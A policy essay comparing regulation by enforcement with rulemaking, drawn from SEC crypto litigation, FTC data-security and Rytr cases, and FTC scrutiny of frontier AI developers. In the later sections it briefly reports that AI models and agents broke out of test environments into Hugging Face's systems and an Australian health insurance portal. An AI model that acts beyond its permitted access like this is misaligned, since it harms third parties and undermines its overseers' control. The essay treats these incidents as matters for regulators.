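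The consulting firm Cornerstone Research counted 125 crypto enforcement actions by the SEC under Gary Gensler, its chair from April 2021 to January 2025, compared with 70 under the previous chair, Jay Clayton. Many of these cases alleged fraud, which was clearly illegal, so the totals overstate how many companies faced an unclear law.

Officials' public remarks made the law harder to interpret. In May 2021 Gensler told Congress that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at the SEC or the CFTC, and that only Congress could really address this. Three months later Gensler said there was "actually a lot of clarity" about whether securities law applied. The two statements could be reconciled, since a law can clearly apply to a business without suiting it, but they would have given an exchange little help in deciding whether it could lawfully stay open.

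### Two judges, one courthouse

Court rulings eventually clarify an open standard if they agree. In July 2023, two federal judges in Manhattan issued conflicting rulings within three weeks of each other. In the SEC's case against Ripple Labs over a token called XRP, Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple's direct sales to large investors were investment contracts, because those buyers could expect the company to use their money to raise XRP's value. She held that Ripple's sales on exchanges were not investment contracts, because buyers there usually had no idea whether their money went to Ripple or to another trader.

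In the SEC's case against Terraform Labs, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the distinction between people who buy from the company and people who buy on an exchange. He reasoned that a promoter's public promises can lead both groups equally to expect profits.

Neither judge had much sympathy for the fair notice defence. Torres rejected it for Ripple's direct sales, and Rakoff thought Terraform was trying to "manufacture" a problem by comparing the SEC's arguments with a position the agency had never adopted. The rulings make sense for companies that sold tokens to raise money, which is close to what the Howey company did with its groves. The exchanges had a better argument, because the judges disagreed about trading between strangers, which was the exchanges' business.

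A third Manhattan judge, Katherine Polk Failla, let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase proceed in March 2024. In January 2025 she allowed Coinbase to appeal before trial, which required her to find substantial ground for a difference of opinion about how the law applied to trading on an exchange. That was seven and a half years after the DAO report, and the SEC had already brought well over a hundred cases.

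### Coinbase asks for a rule

In July 2022, eleven months before the SEC sued it, Coinbase petitioned the agency to write rules on when a digital asset is a security and how its issuers and traders could comply. The company described several ways existing regulations did not fit digital assets. For example, a broker must keep "physical possession or control" of a customer's securities, but nobody can physically hold a token. A decentralised network may have no one in charge who could register it or make the required disclosures.

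After nine months without an answer from the SEC, Coinbase asked the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, to order a reply. In December 2023 the SEC denied Coinbase's petition in one paragraph. It said it did not agree that existing law was unworkable, it had other priorities, and what it learned from its ongoing work on crypto might inform any later decision.

Coinbase appealed and asked the court to order the SEC to start writing rules. On 13 January 2025 all three judges declined, but they also found the SEC's refusal unlawful.

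### Why the SEC did not have to make rules

Coinbase argued that the SEC's lawsuits amounted to a major change of policy, and that an agency making such a change should use rulemaking by default. Rulemaking would require the agency to explain its legal authority, consider the important problems and give companies fair notice. The Third Circuit replied that Coinbase had confused reasons for throwing out an enforcement action with reasons for ordering a rule. If the SEC sued without legal authority or fair warning, the company could raise that defense in the lawsuit, and a judge could dismiss the case. Coinbase could not name a case in which a court had found that an agency wrongly made law through adjudication and had then ordered the agency to write a rule.

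The judges also rejected Coinbase's argument that Chenery lets agencies make policy case by case only in special situations. They added that an agency can be confident enough to sue over one token while still needing more information before it writes a rule for all tokens. This is a fair point, but it helps the agency more than the company it sues, because the agency can ask a court for penalties while treating its own understanding as provisional.

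Coinbase also argued that the facts behind existing regulations had changed, because the SEC had written them for a market in which companies could comply. Courts sometimes make an agency reconsider on this ground, but only when the agency based an earlier decision on a particular fact that later changed. In one case, the Department of Agriculture had declined to ban certain devices used on show horses, relying on tests that seemed to support allowing them, and had commissioned a university study. When the study contradicted those tests, the department barely responded, and a court ordered it to explain itself or start a new rulemaking. Coinbase could not identify any SEC decision that rested on a similar assumption.

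The majority thought the DAO report had given the industry fair notice that some digital assets could be securities. Remarks by individual officials did not change the SEC's position, and Coinbase had acknowledged this in its 2021 stock-market filing. Coinbase objected that "facts and circumstances" was not a test. The judges answered that an agency does not have to list every application of a law in advance, because policymaking through cases would otherwise be impossible.

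The judges held that the DAO report gave enough warning of the SEC's general position. They left open whether the SEC's treatment of a particular token might depart so far from past practice that a penalty would be unfair, and they expected companies to raise that argument when the SEC sued them. Steptoe's *Crypto Wine and Ill-Fitting Regulatory Bottles* summarises this part of the ruling more broadly, as finding the DAO report sufficient for fair notice.

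### Why the refusal was still unlawful

Courts are very lenient when they review an agency's refusal to make a rule, but the agency has to give reasons a court can follow. The Third Circuit held that any of the SEC's three reasons could have been enough if the agency had explained it. The SEC had said it disagreed with Coinbase's concerns without saying why. Its lawyers later argued that successful lawsuits showed that existing law was workable, but the SEC had not said this when it refused Coinbase's petition, and under the first Chenery decision it could not add the reason afterwards.

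The SEC had cited all 43 rules on its agenda as evidence that it had other priorities. The judges compared this with a case in which the workplace safety agency had declined to regulate metalworking fluids. That agency had named three hazards as more urgent and explained why they were more dangerous. The SEC had also said that its current work might inform later decisions, which the judges described as "many words that mean very little".

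Two and a half years after Coinbase asked the SEC for rules, the Third Circuit sent the petition back to the agency for a better explanation of its refusal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *3rd Circuit Rules for Coinbase* (2025) notes that the decision left intact the SEC's wide discretion to choose between rules and cases.

The judges did explain when they might order an agency to make a rule, and their example is more relevant to AI than to crypto. In 2002 the same court told the workplace safety agency to speed up a rule on hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer. The agency had been working on the rule for almost ten years and said it might need another ten or twenty. It had estimated that exposure over a working lifetime could cause 88 to 342 extra cancer deaths per thousand workers.

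Coinbase's interests, by contrast, were mainly economic. Someone petitioning for safety rules on frontier AI could point to a risk to human life. They would still need an agency with power over the subject, and probably a long delay and official evidence of the danger. No agency has yet published an estimate for AI as specific as the one for chromium.

### Judge Bibas on "enforcement-by-surprise"

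Bibas agreed with the whole ruling but wrote separately about the Constitution. Due process requires fair notice of any penalty meant to punish or deter, whatever Congress calls it. The SEC was seeking fines from exchanges in cases with no evident victims. Bibas thought that such fines were in effect criminal and that judges in later cases must block penalties a company could not reasonably have foreseen.

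The opinion gives several examples of mixed signals from the SEC. The SEC's complaint against Coinbase identified six tokens as securities. Binance also listed those tokens, but the complaint against Binance left them out. Two brokers accepted Gensler's invitation to "come in and register", and the SEC then told them they could deal only in Bitcoin and Ether. At the hearing in this case, the SEC's lawyer would not say whether Bitcoin was a security, although Gensler had called it a "non-security commodity" earlier that year.

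The mismatched lists are the weakest of these examples because the SEC said in both complaints that its list was incomplete, so leaving a token out did not mean that it was lawful to trade. The brokers' experience is more troubling because they had done what the chair asked. If registered brokers could handle only two assets, the invitation to register was close to a ban that the SEC had never proposed as a rule. Bibas suspected this, and noted that a rule banning the industry would have faced a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

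This part of the opinion is not binding. Davis Wright Tremaine treats it as dicta, meaning remarks not needed to decide the case, and Bibas accepted that the constitutional issue was premature. Bibas also thought a regulation might be unnecessary, since the SEC could simply state its position clearly. His point weakens the argument that fair notice requires notice-and-comment rulemaking. A company needs to know the rule before it acts, but it can learn the rule from guidance or a well-explained decision, as long as the agency penalises only later conduct.

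### The SEC's defence

The SEC maintained that old law covers new products and that companies avoiding registration knew the risk. The first claim has strong support. Congress defined "security" broadly, and the Supreme Court has explained that sellers could design products to fall just outside a more exact definition. If the SEC had announced in 2018 that a token was exempt from securities law whenever it gave access to a service, promoters would have attached trivial services to their tokens. The majority also pointed out that law often prohibits things people would like to do, so a business has no right to rules that make its product legal.

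The SEC's best evidence that companies knowingly took a risk was Coinbase's own screening process. Before listing a token, the company filled in a questionnaire based on the four parts of the Howey test. The SEC cited this in its lawsuit as proof that Coinbase knew the law. Bibas replied that using a company's attempt to comply against it gives companies little reason to try.

A company can know that a test exists without knowing how an agency will apply it. General Electric knew that the EPA regulated PCBs. But an exchange could decline to list a doubtful token and forgo some trading fees, an option that General Electric may have lacked. The SEC's defence is therefore convincing for a company that sold something resembling a share, and reasonable for an exchange that listed a token it had strong reasons to doubt. It is weak for fines over tokens on which the SEC's own lawyers would not take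 a position.

Frontier AI developers could end up in Coinbase's position, because the largest publish frameworks describing the dangers they test for. If the FTC sued over an untested release, its lawyers would quote the developer's framework to show that the developer had known of the danger. That seems fair if the company ignored its own plan. It would be much less fair to penalise a developer for failing a test it had invented and no other company was running.

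### The reversal

The Third Circuit ruled one week before President Trump took office, so explaining the refusal fell to the new administration, as Ropes & Gray's *Third Circuit Coinbase Decision Pressures SEC on Crypto Rulemaking* (2025) noted. On 21 January 2025 the SEC's acting chair, Mark Uyeda, set up a Crypto Task Force under Commissioner Hester Peirce, a longtime critic of the enforcement campaign.

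In late February the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, saying that it was reforming its approach to the industry and that the decision did not reflect any view of the merits. That spring it also dropped its cases against the exchanges Kraken and Binance. In August the SEC and Ripple abandoned their appeals, which left in place a $125 million penalty for Ripple's direct sales. Coinbase's appeal on trading through exchanges ended with its case, so the appeals court never settled the question that had divided the Manhattan judges.

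The SEC published its new reading of the law in March 2026, after receiving more than 300 written submissions. In it, the SEC and CFTC divide crypto assets into five categories. Digital commodities, such as Bitcoin, get their value from a working network and from supply and demand. The SEC says that digital commodities, digital collectibles and digital tools are not themselves securities. Digital securities are securities, and stablecoins, which usually track the dollar, may or may not be.

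The release's 18 examples of digital commodities include XRP, Solana and Cardano. The SEC had called Solana and Cardano securities when it sued Coinbase and Binance. Another example is LBRY Credits, the token of a small company that the SEC sued in 2021. The SEC won that case in 2022, and LBRY shut down the following year.

Under the release, a token that is not a security can still be sold under an investment contract, just as an orange grove can. The SEC could therefore say that LBRY broke the law through the promises it made when it sold the tokens. LBRY's treatment is not necessarily an admission of error, even though it looks like one. Even so, LBRY lost its business after fighting the SEC, while Coinbase, Kraken and Binance paid no penalty in the cases that the SEC dropped in 2025.

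### Regulation Crypto Assets

On 18 August 2026 the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, which would create a simpler way to sell tokens that are subject to an investment contract. The March release had not created one. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Proposes ‘Regulation Crypto Assets,’ Creating Tailored Crypto Offering Exemptions* (2026) calls the 402-page proposal the SEC's first formal attempt at a regime designed for these offerings.

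According to Paul Hastings' *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets*, one proposed exemption would let a new project raise up to $5 million over four years, and another would let an issuer raise up to $75 million in each 12-month period. Issuers using the larger exemption would have to provide financial statements and regular reports. The proposal would also override state registration requirements for these offerings and for some later trading.

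Its most important part for fair notice is a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a token would no longer count as subject to an investment contract. Bibas had observed that some tokens might start as securities and later become something else. Under the safe harbour, an issuer would know how to show that its token had made that change, which the SEC never explained in its lawsuits.

The comment period ended on 20 October 2026, and the regulation remains a proposal. Congress might supersede it with legislation. Venable's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Rules Called "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) explains that the CLARITY Act would move much of the authority over crypto to the CFTC, but the Senate left for its August recess without advancing the bill. Paul Atkins, who became SEC chair in April 2025, has said that Congress must provide a durable framework, according to EconoTimes' *SEC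 Sets Oct. 20 Deadline for Comments on Crypto Offering Plan* (2026).

### Did rules bring certainty, or did new leadership?

The order of events suggests that the exchanges became safe from the SEC because its leadership changed position. Coinbase's legal risk fell sharply in February 2025, when the SEC dropped its case. The interpretation came almost 13 months later and the proposed regulation a year and a half later. No new rule protected the exchanges in the meantime.

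That kind of safety protects a company against only one possible opponent. In April 2025 Oregon's attorney general sued Coinbase under state securities law and said states had to act because federal regulators were giving up. Private buyers can also sue over unregistered securities, and the SEC cannot withdraw their claims. The March release would help a company in such a case but would not decide it, because the SEC and CFTC acknowledge that Howey remains binding, and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The SEC also says it may revise the interpretation after considering comments.

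A final regulation would protect companies more. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is not liable for anything it does in good faith to conform with an SEC rule, even if the SEC later repeals the rule or a court strikes it down. It is less clear whether an interpretive release gives the same protection. A future chair could repeal Regulation Crypto Assets, but could not then punish a company for relying on it. This is the strongest fair-notice argument for a regulation, and it depends on a clause in that Act. A statute on frontier AI would need a similar clause to give developers the same assurance.

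The industry probably also did not want certainty for its own sake. Suppose Gensler's SEC had granted Coinbase's petition in 2022 and, after a few years, issued a rule declaring every token except Bitcoin a security. Exchanges would have known clearly what the law required, but they would have had hardly any business left. Reed Smith's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from “Regulation by Enforcement”* (2026) reports that Atkins has described the earlier approach as fitting a "square peg in a round hole", which is a complaint about what the law required. Companies that object to regulation by enforcement often object to the regulation itself as well, but courts can use fair notice only to address how it is enforced.

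A rulemaking in 2022 would have been valuable even if it had led to a strict rule. The SEC would have had to say which tokens it meant to cover and answer the objection about physical possession. The exchanges could then have challenged the rule in court without waiting for the SEC to accuse them of breaking it.

### The SEC's record on AI

The SEC has used both methods on AI. In July 2023 it proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology to interact with customers. It worried, for example, that a trading app might learn to encourage frequent trades because the broker profits from them. A firm would have had to eliminate such conflicts of interest or neutralise their effect. Critics thought the definition of the technology was so broad that it could cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with 13 others, before any firm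 had to comply.

The SEC's lawsuits over false claims about AI have lasted longer. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In April 2025, under the new leadership, the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million, alleging that the founder told investors AI completed customers' purchases when overseas workers were doing most of it by hand.

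These cases raise hardly any fair-notice problem, because everyone who raises money knows that lying to investors is illegal. The SEC could bring them without a new rule, and it kept bringing them after its chair changed. But they give no guidance to a broker whose AI works as advertised and persuades customers to trade too much. The 2023 proposal would have covered that broker. Without it, the SEC would have to rely on the general duties that brokers and advisers already owe their customers, and the first firm it sued could make many of Coinbase's arguments.

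## What do regulators learn from bringing cases one at a time?

When the SEC refused Coinbase's request for crypto rules, one reason it gave was that its current work might inform a later decision. The judges thought the SEC had explained this badly, but the underlying idea is reasonable, because an agency can use cases to learn about a technology before it commits to a general rule.

An investigator with a subpoena can read emails in which engineers discussed a fault before it hurt anyone. Companies rarely volunteer such emails when they comment on a draft rule. Each case also settles a narrow point, so a mistake affects one company and the agency can correct it in a later case. Someone drafting a general rule has to anticipate the whole range of conduct at once.

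The law professor David Shapiro made the classic comparison of the two approaches in a 1965 Harvard Law Review article, *The Choice of Rulemaking or Adjudication in the Development of Administrative Policy*. Shapiro accepted that cases give an agency flexibility but thought agencies should use rulemaking more. Rulemaking lets everyone affected comment, and the agency can choose its subject instead of waiting for a suitable dispute. Competitors come under the new policy on the same day, and they can look it up in one place. Shapiro also noticed that agencies like cases partly because they can depart from their earlier decisions more easily than from their own regulations, which they must obey until they amend them.

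That freedom suits an agency that is still learning, because the agency can drop a bad idea quickly. It is less helpful to companies trying to predict from the same cases what the agency will do next.

An agency also sees only the harms that surface, which can mislead it about their causes. Suppose 80 of 100 companies that suffered a data breach had stored passwords in plain text. That would be weak evidence that the practice led to the breaches if 80 of every 100 companies that escaped a breach had done the same. An agency that investigates only breached companies will never see the second group. If nearly every company settles, judges rarely check the agency's facts or its reading of the law.

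### The FTC's data-security cases

The FTC's work on data security is a good test because it lasted many years and relied almost entirely on cases. Most American companies have never had a detailed federal rule on protecting customers' data. The FTC instead brought cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

The Federal Trade Commission began with companies that had broken their privacy promises. In 2002 it settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised customers privacy and then sent an email that revealed the addresses of nearly 700 people who had signed up for medication reminders. In 2005, in a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a retail chain whose customers' card details had been stolen, it alleged that poor security was unfair even without a broken promise. Policy made through cases is supposed to develop this way, with the agency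 taking an easy case first and a harder one once it has some experience.

In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the best-known defence of this record, Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC's settlements worked like common law, which judges build up by deciding one dispute after another. Hardly any of the cases had led to a court ruling, but privacy lawyers studied each complaint and consent order and advised their clients accordingly. The FTC had begun by holding companies to their own promises, but over time it came to expect certain basic protections from all of them.

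This is a convincing description of what lawyers do. But the FTC can take a different view in the next case, and a company may settle even when the FTC's case is weak, because fighting it would cost more. The lawyers Solove and Hartzog describe were learning what the FTC wanted, which might differ from what the law required or what kept data safe.

No appeals court fully tested the FTC's theory until FTC v. Wyndham (2015), thirteen years after the Eli Lilly settlement. Hackers had broken into the hotel company's network three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took data on more than 619,000 customers, which led to over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords. The Third Circuit held that the FTC's power over unfair practices covered poor data security and rejected the company's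 fair notice defence.

The court's reasons partly support Solove and Hartzog. It compared the FTC's allegations against Wyndham with those in a 2006 complaint against a card-processing company and found them very similar, so Wyndham could have learned from that complaint. But it agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were of little use as guidance, because they contained no admission of liability and mostly listed what each company had to do in future. If that is right, the most useful thing an agency can publish from a settled case is a detailed account of what went wrong.

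### What the FTC learned by losing

LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, refused to settle. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a security company, found the file in 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services and later gave the FTC information about the leak.

The litigation tested evidence that a settlement would have left untested. A former Tiversa employee testified that the company had invented evidence of the file spreading across the internet, and the FTC's administrative judge believed the testimony. The judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not shown that anyone was likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners overruled the judge in 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had largely stopped operating by then, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme.

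In LabMD v. FTC (2018), an appeals court struck down the FTC's order against LabMD. The court assumed that LabMD's poor security had been unfair but held that the order was too vague to enforce. The order told LabMD to overhaul its security without saying which practices to stop or what would count as enough, so a court asked to punish a violation would have had to invent the standard itself.

The FTC had put similar wording into its settlements for years. After the LabMD ruling, it rewrote its standard order to list particular safeguards, such as encryption and staff training, and to require outside assessors to show the evidence for their conclusions. This is the clearest example of learning in the series, and it came from a case the company fought. The companies that settled had agreed to the vague wording and had little reason to challenge it.

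The FTC suffered another defeat in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), when the Supreme Court unanimously held that a provision the agency had used for decades to recover money for consumers allowed only injunctions. A lower court had ordered the defendant, a payday lender, to pay about $1.3 billion. The FTC can still seek money, but more slowly. It must first win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is hard to show when the conduct involves a new kind of AI product rather than a swindle.

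The FTC has better remedies when a company breaks a rule. It can seek civil penalties for knowing violations and ask a court for compensation without first bringing an administrative case. Congress gave it similar remedies under the online subscription statute, which is why it could reach a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon after AMG. A first case under Section 5 alone usually leads only to an order about future conduct. The FTC can therefore try a new theory fairly safely, since the first defendant rarely pays much, but a rich AI developer also has little financial reason to be careful before that first case.

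### Five AI cases in one day

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of actions against five companies. According to Mintz (2024), the FTC wanted to apply its existing powers over unfair and deceptive conduct to AI. Three of the companies had used excitement about AI to sell business schemes, and another, DoNotPay, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Arnold & Porter (2024) considered these four cases squarely within the FTC's traditional work.

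The FTC learned little about AI from the first four cases because it could decide them without doing so. Selling a robot lawyer that cannot do a lawyer's work is deceptive for the same reason as selling a diet pill that does not work. The fifth case, against Rytr, was the only one that raised a new question about the technology. It was also the only one that divided the commissioners, who voted three to two along party lines, according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

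### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold an AI writing service with 43 uses, including emails, blog posts, song lyrics and customer reviews. For a review, a user typed in a product name or a few keywords, chose a tone and received up to three drafts at a time. A $29 monthly subscription allowed unlimited text of every kind.

The FTC alleged that the tool added specific details the user had never supplied, so a review posted unchanged would almost certainly be false. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) repeats the complaint's figures from Rytr's records. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. Someone posting one honest review a day would need 27 years to reach that number. The complaint also counted 114 subscribers who had each generated more than 1,000 reviews and 630 who had generated more than 100. Even if these groups overlap,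 their members generated over 380,000 drafts.

The FTC alleged that Rytr was liable for giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities", or tools, to deceive people. It also alleged that the service was unfair. National Law Review explains that readers could not protect themselves because they could not tell the reviews from real ones, and the FTC thought the tool had little or no legitimate use to outweigh the harm. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the settlement, arguing that fake reviews persist because the people and platforms responsible for them rarely face consequences.

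Two Republican commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) traced the first theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that had put false wool labels on its products. The FTC had since used the theory against people who supplied misleading sales material or things with no honest purpose, such as boards made for illegal lotteries. But Rytr's tool could also help someone write a truthful review. Ferguson argued that if possible misuse made a product illegal, the FTC could also prosecute the makers of pencils and printers.

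Ferguson accepted that the supplier of a product with both honest and dishonest uses is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use it to break the law. In one earlier case, a clockmaker had licensed its name to a company that it knew was using the name to mislead buyers. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew anything similar about its customers.

Holyoak focused on unfairness, arguing that any harm was speculative because the complaint did not identify any Rytr draft that someone had posted. Holyoak also argued that the complaint left out the benefits of a drafting tool, which might remind a buyer reviewing dog shampoo to mention whether the dog was shedding more.

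The dissenters were right about the gap in the evidence, but they gave too little weight to the numbers. A supplier whose records show one customer generating 10,000 reviews arguably has reason to ask what the customer is doing with them. That volume would not prove liability under Ferguson's test, but it would justify finding out more. Because Rytr settled, neither side had to produce evidence of how customers used the drafts. In a contested case, the FTC might have traced some of them to review sites, or Rytr might have shown that customers used them for something innocent.

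### The order and its cancellation

In December 2024 the FTC finalized the settlement, which banned Rytr from selling any review-writing service for 20 years. Rytr had already stopped offering one, so the order mattered more as a message to other companies. Holyoak had warned that officials may put theories into settlements that a court would probably reject, and that other companies track those settlements and change their products anyway.

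The ban lasted about a year. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy. By then Ferguson was chair and Holyoak had left, and the commission voted two to nothing.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* closely follows the reasoning of the two dissents. The commissioners added that an order not based on a legal violation could not benefit consumers and therefore only burdened innovation. Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so again nobody argued the other side.

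Both decisions rested on the same complaint. The FTC had learned nothing more about whether Rytr's customers had posted fake reviews, and no court had ruled on the agency's theory. The outcome changed because the commission's members had changed. A company that had dropped a legitimate writing feature in early 2025 for fear of the order would have lost sales because of a theory the FTC abandoned within the year.

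Advertising Law Updates' *No More Rytr's Block* (2025) reports that more FTC orders were reopened in 2025 than in any earlier year, and suggests that this will make companies trust settlements less. The reopenings are a serious problem for Solove and Hartzog's comparison with common law, because courts usually treat earlier decisions as binding and explain what justifies the change when they overrule themselves.

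In August 2024, six weeks before the Rytr complaint, all five FTC commissioners, including Ferguson and Holyoak, approved a rule that prohibits businesses from writing, selling or buying fake reviews. The FTC used its slower rulemaking procedure but finished in less than two years. Cancelling the Rytr order left the rule in force. The commissioners agreed that fake reviews should be prohibited, but not on when to blame a company whose tool people use to write them.

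### The 2026 statement on accuracy

Next, on 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it called the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 might override state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC argues that developers have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as possible. A developer may therefore be deceiving customers if it secretly trains a model to pursue another aim, such as correcting what the developer regards as historical injustices when the model answers factual questions. Ordinary hallucinations do not count as deception unless the company misleads people about how often they happen. A company can avoid liability by disclosing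 its aims, but a sentence "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

The statement would also apply to a company that changed its outputs to comply with state law. The FTC's main example is Colorado's revised AI law. The agency worries that a developer facing liability for customers' discriminatory decisions might quietly alter its model's outputs to those customers.

Groups that disagree about much else objected to the FTC's draft policy statement. ICLE, a research centre that often warns against excessive regulation, told the FTC that the draft gave little practical guidance and few examples of violations. It also pointed out that major developers already warn users about inaccurate answers. The privacy group EPIC objected to using a policy statement to discourage companies from obeying state law. It argued in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that only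 Congress could override those laws in this way. ICLE likewise doubted that state AI laws make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

Free speech was another common objection. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. ICLE compared choices about training a model to the editorial judgement behind a search engine's results or a social media feed. The FTC could reply that it is regulating what companies claim about their products, which is speech that the Constitution protects less strongly. That is a good answer for a false advertisement, but a weaker one if the FTC has to decide which answer to a political question is accurate before it can say the developer distorted it.

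The FTC took comments until 31 July, and no final version appears to have followed.

### Would a statement teach companies more than cases?

A policy statement has advantages over a single case. A regulator can use one to address the whole industry before accusing anyone, and to separate issues that a single case would leave mixed together, as the FTC's draft does with hallucinations and deliberate steering. The FTC also asked for comments, which BCLP calls a "curious step" for such a weak form of guidance. The comments gave the FTC objections that Rytr had no reason to make once it had settled.

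The draft's main weakness is that it contains no facts to learn from. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) complains that the FTC did not identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that terms such as "accuracy" and "best output" are not clearly defined, especially for general-purpose systems that must also be safe.

That last difficulty matters for frontier models. Suppose a developer trains its model to give vague answers to detailed questions about making nerve agents, deliberately denying users the accurate answers they wanted. The FTC would presumably not sue over this, and a general disclosure that the model limits dangerous information might be enough. But a developer cannot be sure of that from the draft. One decided case, with an actual model, question and advertisement, would give its lawyers something to compare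 its product with.

An agency can also withdraw guidance faster than a consent order. Frazier (2025), in *Clear Rules, Bold Innovation*, criticised the FTC for removing online advice on subjects such as chatbots and children's data. Frazier thought start-ups would suffer most, because large companies can pay lawyers to deal with the uncertainty. To cancel the Rytr consent order, by contrast, the FTC had to hold a vote and publish an explanation.

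When the FTC already understands a practice, a statement with worked examples probably informs companies better than a case would. The FTC needs to investigate a new practice before it issues a statement. In 2026 the FTC announced a theory of hidden steering without describing a case of it, so companies learned what worried the commissioners but not how they would recognise a violation.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

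The FTC now has real incidents to investigate. In the summer of 2026, it opened a probe that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models. On 14 October, it sent the two developers document demands of more than 50 pages each. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the FTC also plans to make executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News.

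Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson now objects to describing AI agents as if they were people, because it might help companies avoid responsibility for what their tools do. This is consistent with the Rytr dissent, because a company that uses a tool is in a different position from one that sells it. Rytr's customers decided what to do with its drafts, whereas OpenAI was running its own models when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

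The Rytr reasoning would matter more if a customer used a frontier model to attack a hospital. The developer might have published test results showing that its model could help hackers, so it would know about the general danger. Under Ferguson's test, it would probably also need reason to know what that customer was planning. A developer could learn this by monitoring its users closely, so a regulator relying on this test would need to impose a separate duty to monitor. Otherwise, the test would reward developers for not checking how customers use their models.

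### Learning from rare disasters

The FTC could develop its data-security policy slowly because breaches were common and most were survivable. Frontier AI produces far fewer cases, and the worst may be intolerable. Suppose every release of a frontier model carries the same independent chance p of a disaster, and there have been n releases without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, officials can rule out only values of p for which (1 − p)^n is below 0.05. The table applies this formula to a rate of ten releases a year.

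| Releases without a disaster | Years needed | Highest chance per release that officials cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 26% |
| 30 | 3 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% |
| 300 | 30 | 1% |

The developer in the earlier illustration had a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. Officials who relied only on a clean record would need about thirty years to rule out a risk that large, and by then they could infer almost nothing about the latest models from the first ones. Tests and knowledge of how the models work can narrow the range of risk estimates much sooner, but officials don't get either by waiting for cases.

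Near misses are more common than disasters, and an agency can learn from them if the two have the same causes. That seems likely for the 2026 break-ins, since a badly isolated test environment would be more dangerous with a more capable model inside it. It is less likely for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because there may be no minor version of that event to investigate.

The FTC's legal powers also influence what it will learn. Its probe is about consumer protection, so it has good reason to ask what OpenAI and Anthropic told their customers about safety. Hugging Face and the Australian patients whose health insurance portal an OpenAI agent breached were not harmed by relying on the companies' advertising. The FTC could try to bring an unfairness case over their harm, but a deception case would be easier to bring and would reveal more about the companies' marketing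 than about their test environments.

Having only a few developers helps in some ways. The FTC can investigate each one thoroughly, and a developer with billions of dollars can afford to fight a weak legal theory, as LabMD did with much greater harm to itself. But the FTC took thirteen years to get from its first data-security settlement to the Wyndham ruling, and even a quarter of that time would cover several generations of frontier models.

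An investigation like this one can discourage candour, just as large damages awards could. US aviation addresses this by collecting confidential reports of near misses through NASA, which does not regulate pilots. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach, but this protection excludes crimes and accidents. A similar arrangement for AI developers would probably produce more candid reports than 50-page subpoenas do. It would need exceptions for reckless conduct, and regulators would still need the power to demand documents from companies that stayed silent.

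The FTC can also publish its findings without winning a case. In January 2025, its staff released a study of partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. Ferguson objected to a section that speculated about effects on competition but thought the rest was useful. A similar factual report on the 2026 incidents, with security details removed, could reach every developer even if the FTC settled with OpenAI and Anthropic or never sued them.

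## Can approval of each product keep up with changing technology?

The FTC usually acts after a company has put a product on the market, and it must prove its case to win. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also works one product at a time, but it decides before the maker may sell the product, and the maker has to supply the evidence. A drug company that lacks proof therefore cannot sell its drug.

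Congress set up this system for new drugs in 1938. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar system for approving frontier AI models, recounts that in 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Under the 1938 Act, companies had to prove that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had to refuse approval if it had too little information to judge. Since 1962, companies have also had to prove that the drug works.

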